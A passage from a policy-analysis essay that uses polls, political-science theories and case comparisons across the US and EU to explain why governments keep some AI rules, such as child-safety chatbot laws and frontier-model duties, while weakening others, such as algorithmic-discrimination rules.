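The China figure is from February and March and the others are from June and July, so small differences between them mean little. The China question is also ambiguous, because a pessimistic answer could mean expecting either an American defeat or a more dangerous rivalry. Still, even more adults expect AI to harm privacy than expect it to harm children's safety. Yet Congress has not passed a general privacy law, so public worry does not decide which protections survive.

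Annenberg asked about thirteen areas, but not discrimination. Engagious also leaves discrimination off the list of current problems it recommends to campaigners, which covers jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. None of these polls shows whether voters would defend a bias audit as firmly as a chatbot rule for children.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, offer some indirect evidence. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented policies on AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. People chose policies aimed at safety 12 points more often than those aimed at innovation, and the gap was about the same in all three areas. Before the policing questions, participants read a balanced account of benefits and risks, and bias is a common worry about AI in policing. If people only wanted security measures,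 they should have preferred safety much more strongly for warfare.

The preference was strong in the United States, so living in a country that is supposedly in a race doesn't make people indifferent to safety. In China the preference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about growth, but they didn't show participants any messages about the race, so they can't tell whether such messages contributed to this.

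### What the midterms showed

The November 2026 midterms are weaker evidence than the polls, because people voted for candidates rather than individual AI rules. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent issue and expects it to top the new Congress's agenda.

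Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, is more doubtful that AI moved many votes. It says AI didn't seem to decide contests outside some local races and ballot measures. But it adds that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favour safety rules did well.

Both accounts can be right, since candidates may talk about an issue that changes few votes. The safety groups may have succeeded because voters liked their message, or because the groups backed candidates who were going to win anyway. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 57 percent of likely voters disapproved of Trump's performance, which could explain much of the Democrats' victory even if AI had no effect on the vote. In the same poll, 74 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue.

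### Voters or policymakers?

The race argument is more likely to influence policymakers than the public. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". That is one insider's impression, and it could apply to a new export control as well as to a repeal. The campaign for preemption, which would bar states from regulating AI, is better evidence. Only 16 percent of voters, and 20 percent of Republicans, supported such a bar in the AI Policy Institute's poll. The White House has pursued it anyway, and gave the race as a reason in its December 2025 order. Company lobbying may explain much of this persistence, but lobbyists also use the race argument with officials.

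Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did. Many policymakers belong to this group, so they may be somewhat easier to persuade that a rule slows innovation too much. But the group was also more willing than others to give governments authority over AI companies.

The antitrust experiment suggests that voters could still be open to the race argument on rules they seldom hear about. A legislator who wants to weaken a chatbot law can see that 61 percent of adults expect AI to make children less safe online. These polls include no similar figure for hiring audits, so a legislator could drop audit requirements, citing competition with China, without knowing whether voters would mind.

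## Why do some harms stay regulated when others do not?

No single reason explains which AI rules governments keep. American rules against algorithmic discrimination have weakened mainly because the governing party rejects their purpose, while child safety rules have survived because both parties sympathise with the victims. Neither reason explains why the EU delayed its own rules on discrimination. The race argument may have changed the details of one American security order, but the Trump administration was attacking discrimination law on other grounds months before it linked that law to the AI race.

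### Theories of how problems become political

Securitisation theory comes from scholars known as the Copenhagen School. In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that people turn an issue into a security issue by presenting it as a matter of survival. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists the five areas where they thought this could happen: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition, in which treating something as an existential threat serves "to enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures". A leader who succeeds in presenting an issue this way can act quickly, or in secret, on a matter that would normally need a long debate.

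Securitisation theory can predict either tighter or looser AI regulation, depending on which threat leaders name. If the threat is a model that can break into banks, the exceptional measure is control over the model, whereas if it is a Chinese lead, the measure is to remove rules that slow American companies. The race argument is therefore also an attempt at securitisation. The Internet Governance Project (2026) describes the fear of AI and the fear of losing the race as incompatible narratives, and says the Trump administration "wobbles between the two".

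The theory is also vague about when securitisation has succeeded. It requires an audience to accept that something is a threat, but *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, finds that the theory's founders said little about who the audience is or how to recognise its consent. One researcher suggested treating a policy change as the sign of success. That would make the theory circular here, because it would explain a rule's survival by the fact that officials had securitised the harm, and the only evidence of that would be the rule's survival. A fair test has to use what officials said before they decided whether to keep the rule.

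The same review describes Roe's work on the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Tony Blair took Britain into the war with Parliament's formal approval but without the public's moral support. A government could also act on AI without public support. Few American voters want Congress to block state AI laws, but a president can sign an executive order without their consent.

In a 1989 article on causal stories in Political Science Quarterly, the American political scientist Deborah Stone asked how people come to see a misfortune as somebody's fault. She argued that each side of a dispute tells a story about what caused a harm, because the story determines who must pay for it or change their behaviour. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* summarises her four types of causal story, which apply to AI roughly as follows.

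- Accidental: nobody is to blame, as when a storm cuts the power to a hospital's diagnostic software.
- Intentional: someone means to do harm, as when a student makes a fake nude of a classmate.
- Inadvertent: someone acts deliberately but causes harm they didn't intend, as when an employer buys a hiring program without knowing that it is biased.
- Mechanical: a machine does what people built or trained it to do, as when the same program copies an employer's past preference for men.

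A fake nude has an obvious culprit, so a legislator can easily explain whom a law would punish. With a biased hiring program, people can argue over whether to blame the employer, the developer or the historical data. Opponents can also blame the law itself. In April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which attacks "disparate-impact" liability. Under this form of liability, a practice can be illegal because it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even unintentionally. Trump argues that this frightens employers into balancing their workforce by race, and so ends up "mandating, rather than proscribing, discrimination".

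Research on agenda-setting suggests that timing also matters. John Kingdon, another American political scientist, described three "streams" that mostly develop separately: problems that worry people, proposals that specialists have prepared, and political events such as elections. A new law becomes likely when the three meet, often for a short time after a crisis. Advocates therefore keep proposals ready and wait for a suitable problem. According to the review of securitisation research, Léonard and Kaunert have combined Kingdon's model with the Copenhagen School's to study separately each audience that must accept that something is a threat.

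### Six explanations and their predictions

These theories, together with the simpler idea that governments avoid expensive rules, suggest six explanations for the pattern.

1. National threat. A rule survives if officials can describe the harm as a danger to the country. Security measures should be stricter than consumer rules.
2. Low cost to developers. A rule survives if it costs the leading AI developers little, or if it mainly punishes criminals and users. A ban on posting fake nudes should do better than a compulsory safety test.
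3. Sympathetic victims. A rule survives if politicians in every party want to be seen protecting the people it covers. Children should do better than rejected borrowers.
4. Rejected cause. A rule falls if the governing party objects to its aim, whatever it costs. The party should also attack similar rules that have nothing to do with AI.
5. Existing legal model. A rule survives if legislators can adapt a law that already exists. Harms that need a new kind of law should wait longer.
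6. Leap or incident. Rules appear after a visible jump in what AI can do, or after an event that shocks people. Harms that build up quietly should get less attention.

Three pairs of cases can help separate them, because in each pair the government treated two sets of AI rules differently.

### Discrimination and child safety in the United States

Under federal pressure, Colorado repealed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. States run by both parties passed chatbot laws to protect children, and the administration left those laws alone. Perceived threats to the country can't explain this difference, because hardly anyone describes a teenager's attachment to a chatbot as a national threat.

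Cost to developers doesn't explain which harms stay regulated either. A chatbot law changes how an AI company's own product must behave. Colorado's duty also applied to some developers, but much of the work fell on employers, lenders and landlords who used their systems. If the White House had targeted laws based on what they cost leading developers, it would have had at least as much reason to attack the chatbot laws as Colorado's.

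American courts have applied disparate impact to hiring tests since 1971, and Congress later wrote it into the main employment discrimination statute. Laws on companion chatbots had no comparable history, so an existing legal model should have helped rules against discrimination most. The model may even have been a disadvantage, because opponents already had half a century of objections to it.

The rejected-cause explanation fits the evidence much better. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, praises him for positioning America to win the AI race. It also wants a federal framework to distinguish between "protections, such as child safety and transparency" and "Colorado-style ideological mandates". The institute distinguishes these rules by their purpose, and in that passage doesn't compare how long they would delay a developer.

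Sympathy for victims and visible incidents may also explain why some harms stay regulated. Parents whose children died after talking to chatbots have sued the companies and spoken to legislators. Discrimination by software seldom produces such a visible incident with such sympathetic victims.

These three explanations are hard to separate in the United States because they all predict the same result. A bias law limited to older or disabled workers would help distinguish them. Many Republicans who dislike racial diversity programmes might sympathise with a 60-year-old whom software filters out because of her age. If they opposed that law too, they would have to be objecting to disparate-impact rules in general or to the cost. There is some reason to expect opposition, because Order 14281 directs the attorney general to look for ways to override state disparate-impact laws, including those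 that cover age as well as race and sex.

### Federal cyber review and state duties on frontier models

The federal government reviews the hacking skills of new models only if developers agree, while California and New York have passed binding laws on frontier models. Both approaches are meant to prevent catastrophes, so they protect largely the same people. Sympathy for victims therefore doesn't explain why one is voluntary and the other binding, and neither party opposes preventing a catastrophic cyberattack.

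Describing a harm as a national threat does not seem to produce strict rules. The federal government has the intelligence agencies and the army, which states lack, and its officials described Mythos as a danger to banks and national security. Yet the federal measure is less strict than the binding laws that states passed.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that abstract threats are easier to securitise (get accepted as security threats) than concrete ones, because people have no direct experience that contradicts them. It counts export controls on chips as a successful example. Mythos fits this argument poorly, because bankers' worries about it were fairly concrete. Loss of control is a more abstract fear, but it got its own federal promises only after models had broken into real computer systems.

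On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order that set up a voluntary review, the Commerce Department put mandatory export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The Internet Governance Project reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so the company suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

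Trump's order says only that its own provisions on frontier models don't authorise a compulsory licence, and export control is a separate power. The Internet Governance Project therefore slightly overstates its case when it says that Commerce did exactly what the order had promised not to do. The episode is still the clearest example of securitisation in the American record, since officials acted at once and without a public debate. It is also the case that least fits the explanation based on developers' costs, because for eighteen days a leading American company couldn't offer its best models to anyone.

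Apart from that episode, low cost explains the content of these measures well. California, for example, enacted its law only after the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required safety tests. But cost doesn't explain why the state measures are binding and the federal ones are voluntary, since both are fairly light.

Kingdon's ideas are more useful for explaining the state laws. California's legislators already had a proposal from the vetoed bill, and they tried again with a milder version. New York then brought its own law close to California's. An existing template helped both states, but it didn't help in Washington, where Trump revoked Biden's requirement that developers report on powerful AI models. A leap in capability explains the timing of the federal review but not of the state laws, which legislators had passed before Anthropic announced Mythos.

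### Europe's delayed duties and its oversight of models

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, but kept its duties for the most capable general-purpose models and may soon enforce them. The rejected-cause explanation does not fit this case, because the EU's legislators postponed rules against bias even though they call correcting it a substantial public interest.

Sympathy for victims is also a poor explanation for which harms stay regulated. The delayed duties cover AI in schools and medical devices, so children and patients must wait for protection, as job applicants must. The duties on general-purpose models, which were not delayed, are mostly meant to prevent disasters that have no victims yet.

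The existing-model explanation also fails. Guo and Zhang argue that governments turn threats into rules through the institutions they already have, and that Europe's institutions treat AI as a product that needs a certificate. In their analysis of European texts, the most influential terms include "conformity assessment" and "notified body" (an independent organisation that checks products before sale). The high-risk duties follow this model closely, so by this explanation they should have been the most secure part of the AI Act. But European product law depends on detailed technical standards, and those were late. The duties on general-purpose models had no such tradition and relied on a code of practice, which experts finished in under a year.

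The cost explanation in its original form predicts the opposite of what happened in the EU, where legislators kept the rules that burden leading developers and delayed those that burden everyone else. It fits much better if what matters is the cost to domestic businesses, since most frontier developers are American. This version also fits the American record on safety tests, since the leading developers are domestic businesses there.

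The idea that harms stay regulated when they are described as threats fits the EU fairly well, because the duties that survived concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the EU also delayed rules for AI used to keep power and water systems safe, which any government could call a matter of national security. Incidents explain some of the enforcement. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems, but the duties had begun on schedule a year before.

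### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | Discrimination and child safety (US) | Federal review and state duties | Delayed duties and model oversight (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National threat | Wrong about children | Wrong, except for the June export controls | Partly right |
| Low cost to developers | Wrong about discrimination | Right about content, not legal force | Wrong, unless only home businesses count |
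| Sympathetic victims | Right | No prediction | Wrong |
| Rejected cause | Right about discrimination | No prediction | Wrong |
| Existing legal model | Wrong about discrimination | Right about the states only | Wrong |
| Leap or incident | Right | Right about the federal review only | Right about enforcement only |

Three pairs of cases are too few to establish the best explanation by counting cells in the table, and other cases count against the explanations that look strongest. Pensioners who lose their savings to a cloned voice are highly sympathetic, but the White House's 2026 framework would stop states from penalising the developer of the model the criminal used. Australia's Labor government supports equality law, so opposition to that cause doesn't explain why it dropped its mandatory guardrails.

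A leap in capability can also lead governments to remove rules. When DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks treated the advance as a reason to be glad that Biden's AI order had been rescinded. The same administration began to plan a review of new models after Anthropic announced Mythos. The response probably depended on whether people saw the leap as a rival catching up or as a danger to their own banks.

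A better explanation is that a rule is in danger when an organised group at home wants it gone, because it is expensive or because the group dislikes its purpose, and few people can see whom it protects. American and European rules on hiring software meet both conditions. Laws protecting children from chatbots have opponents in the industry but also visible defenders. There are few obvious victims to defend Europe's rules for frontier models, but most of the companies those rules burden are foreign.

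This account is drawn from the same cases it explains, so it needs to be tested on decisions that governments haven't made yet. It predicts that the EU will loosen its limits on training AI with personal data, because many European businesses would gain and most people will never learn that a company used their data. The account would look much weaker if the European Parliament rejected those changes and also brought the hiring duties forward. It also can't explain laws that fail by accident, as Canada's AI act did when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

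### Does the race argument cause the choices?

An argument causes a decision if officials would have decided differently without it. If they would have made the same decision and given another reason, the argument only justifies it. Officials may not know which was true in their own case, so their explanations are not enough to establish it.

A change between two drafts is good evidence that the race argument affected a rule if someone uses the argument after the first draft and nothing else important changes before the second. In May 2026, Trump refused to sign a cyber order, citing the lead over China, and the final order had a shorter review period. This partly meets the standard, but other things also changed between the drafts. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) says the reason for the delay wasn't entirely clear, and some of its sources said several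 chief executives couldn't attend. Fortune (2026) credits lobbying by people in the technology industry. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that Trump changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other industry leaders.

The executives' absence could explain why the ceremony was postponed, but not why the review was shortened. Lobbying could explain both, but the callers may have persuaded Trump by talking about China, so the race argument could still have mattered. A record of the calls would show whether they did. The possible effect was limited, since the two versions differed in few ways besides the length of the review.

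DeepSeek's R1 can't have caused Trump to revoke Biden's AI order, because the Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, before R1 was released. The platform criticized the order for holding back innovation and imposing left-wing ideas on AI, and the promise didn't mention China.

The administration opposes bias rules even where nobody mentions a rival, which makes the AI race a less plausible cause of its opposition to bias rules for AI. The race would be a more plausible cause if the administration had accepted the same rules for paper tests and job interviews. But in April 2025 Trump signed Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" and doesn't mention AI, China or competition with any country. Almost eight months later, he complained that Colorado's law was an obstacle in a race with adversaries.

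The earlier order also addresses much of what the later one does. It directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, withdraws presidential approval of parts of two civil rights regulations from 1966 and 1973, and directs the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state laws of this kind. This is strong evidence that the administration would have opposed Colorado's duty even without an AI race. The AI race argument may still have increased the pressure on states, because the December order gave officials new ways to apply it, though that order targeted state AI laws in general and not only those on discrimination.

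The race argument is also not enough by itself to remove a protection. In the December order, the White House says a national framework should protect children, and in the next sentence says it can ensure that the United States "wins the AI race". Officials who accept the argument still have to choose which rules count as obstacles.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* holds that companies and officials use the language of national security strategically, and that the race argument persists because it serves powerful interests. Companies want less oversight and politicians want a simple story. This is plausible, but an insincere argument can still influence regulation. A lobbyist who doesn't believe that a privacy law would help Beijing may still make that claim because a senator believes it. To find out whether the argument had an effect, researchers should therefore study the people who heard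 it as well as those who made it.

*Techno-Federalism*, by the legal scholar Jason Jia-Xi Wu, puts less weight on rivalry between governments. It argues that technology companies in both the United States and China increasingly act as regulators alongside national and local authorities, and often exploit differences between jurisdictions. That would explain why American companies prefer voluntary reviews and help to write state laws. It doesn't explain the attack on disparate impact, which affects many employers outside the technology industry, or why the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign users.

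American state legislatures could provide a better test, because they consider many similar bills at once. Suppose 40 percent of bias bills pass where opponents don't mention China and 30 percent pass where they do, while the figures for children's chatbot bills are 60 and 58 percent. The race argument would then be associated with a drop of ten points for bias bills and two for chatbot bills. This would support the claim that the argument is selective but wouldn't prove it, because lobbyists might mention China mainly in states where bias bills were already unpopular. Researchers would have to compare states with similar politics and check how legislators planned to vote before the lobbying began.

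### Is the selection sensible priority-setting?

Some people would say that governments are right to treat harms unequally. Legislators have little time and regulators have few experts, so they should start with the dangers that could kill the most people or be impossible to reverse. Suppose a safeguard reduces the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000. On average, it saves ten lives a year. A government could reasonably introduce that safeguard before a bias audit, even if the audit would help thousands of job applicants. Older laws already forbid employers to discriminate, but none was written with self-directed hacking models in mind.

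Practical limits are a good defence of some decisions. Britain's AI Security Institute has a limited number of technical staff, so testing a model for bias leaves them less time to test whether it can help with pathogens. The EU also had a practical reason to start with rules for a handful of large developers, since it didn't have the standards that thousands of smaller companies would need.

The defence that governments are putting the worst harms first is much weaker for the United States. A government that ranked harms by severity would give the worst ones its firmest rules, but the federal duty to remove sexual deepfakes is binding while the White House Accord's promises about catastrophes are voluntary. If the government understands deepfakes better and needs flexibility on dangers that change every few months, that is a reason to write a binding law that regulators can update, not to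 let companies choose whether to comply. Dropping a rule on hiring also frees few people to work on cyberattacks, because employment lawyers can't easily move to testing frontier models.

Another problem with appealing to existing law is that the same administration has been weakening it. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* says Order 14281 pushes agencies to drop pending disparate-impact cases and to ask courts to lift settlements they have already won. The order's wording is a little softer, telling agencies to review those cases and take "appropriate action", but its stated policy leaves little doubt that the aim is to reduce this kind of enforcement.

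Disparate impact is also the part of discrimination law that best suits software. A program has no intentions, and an employer who buys one may not know that it rejects older applicants more often. Without disparate impact, a rejected applicant would have to prove that somebody meant to discriminate. She can still sue for disparate impact under the statute, which an executive order can't repeal, but she would need evidence about how the program treats other people. Colorado's original act would have made companies look for that evidence before anyone sued.
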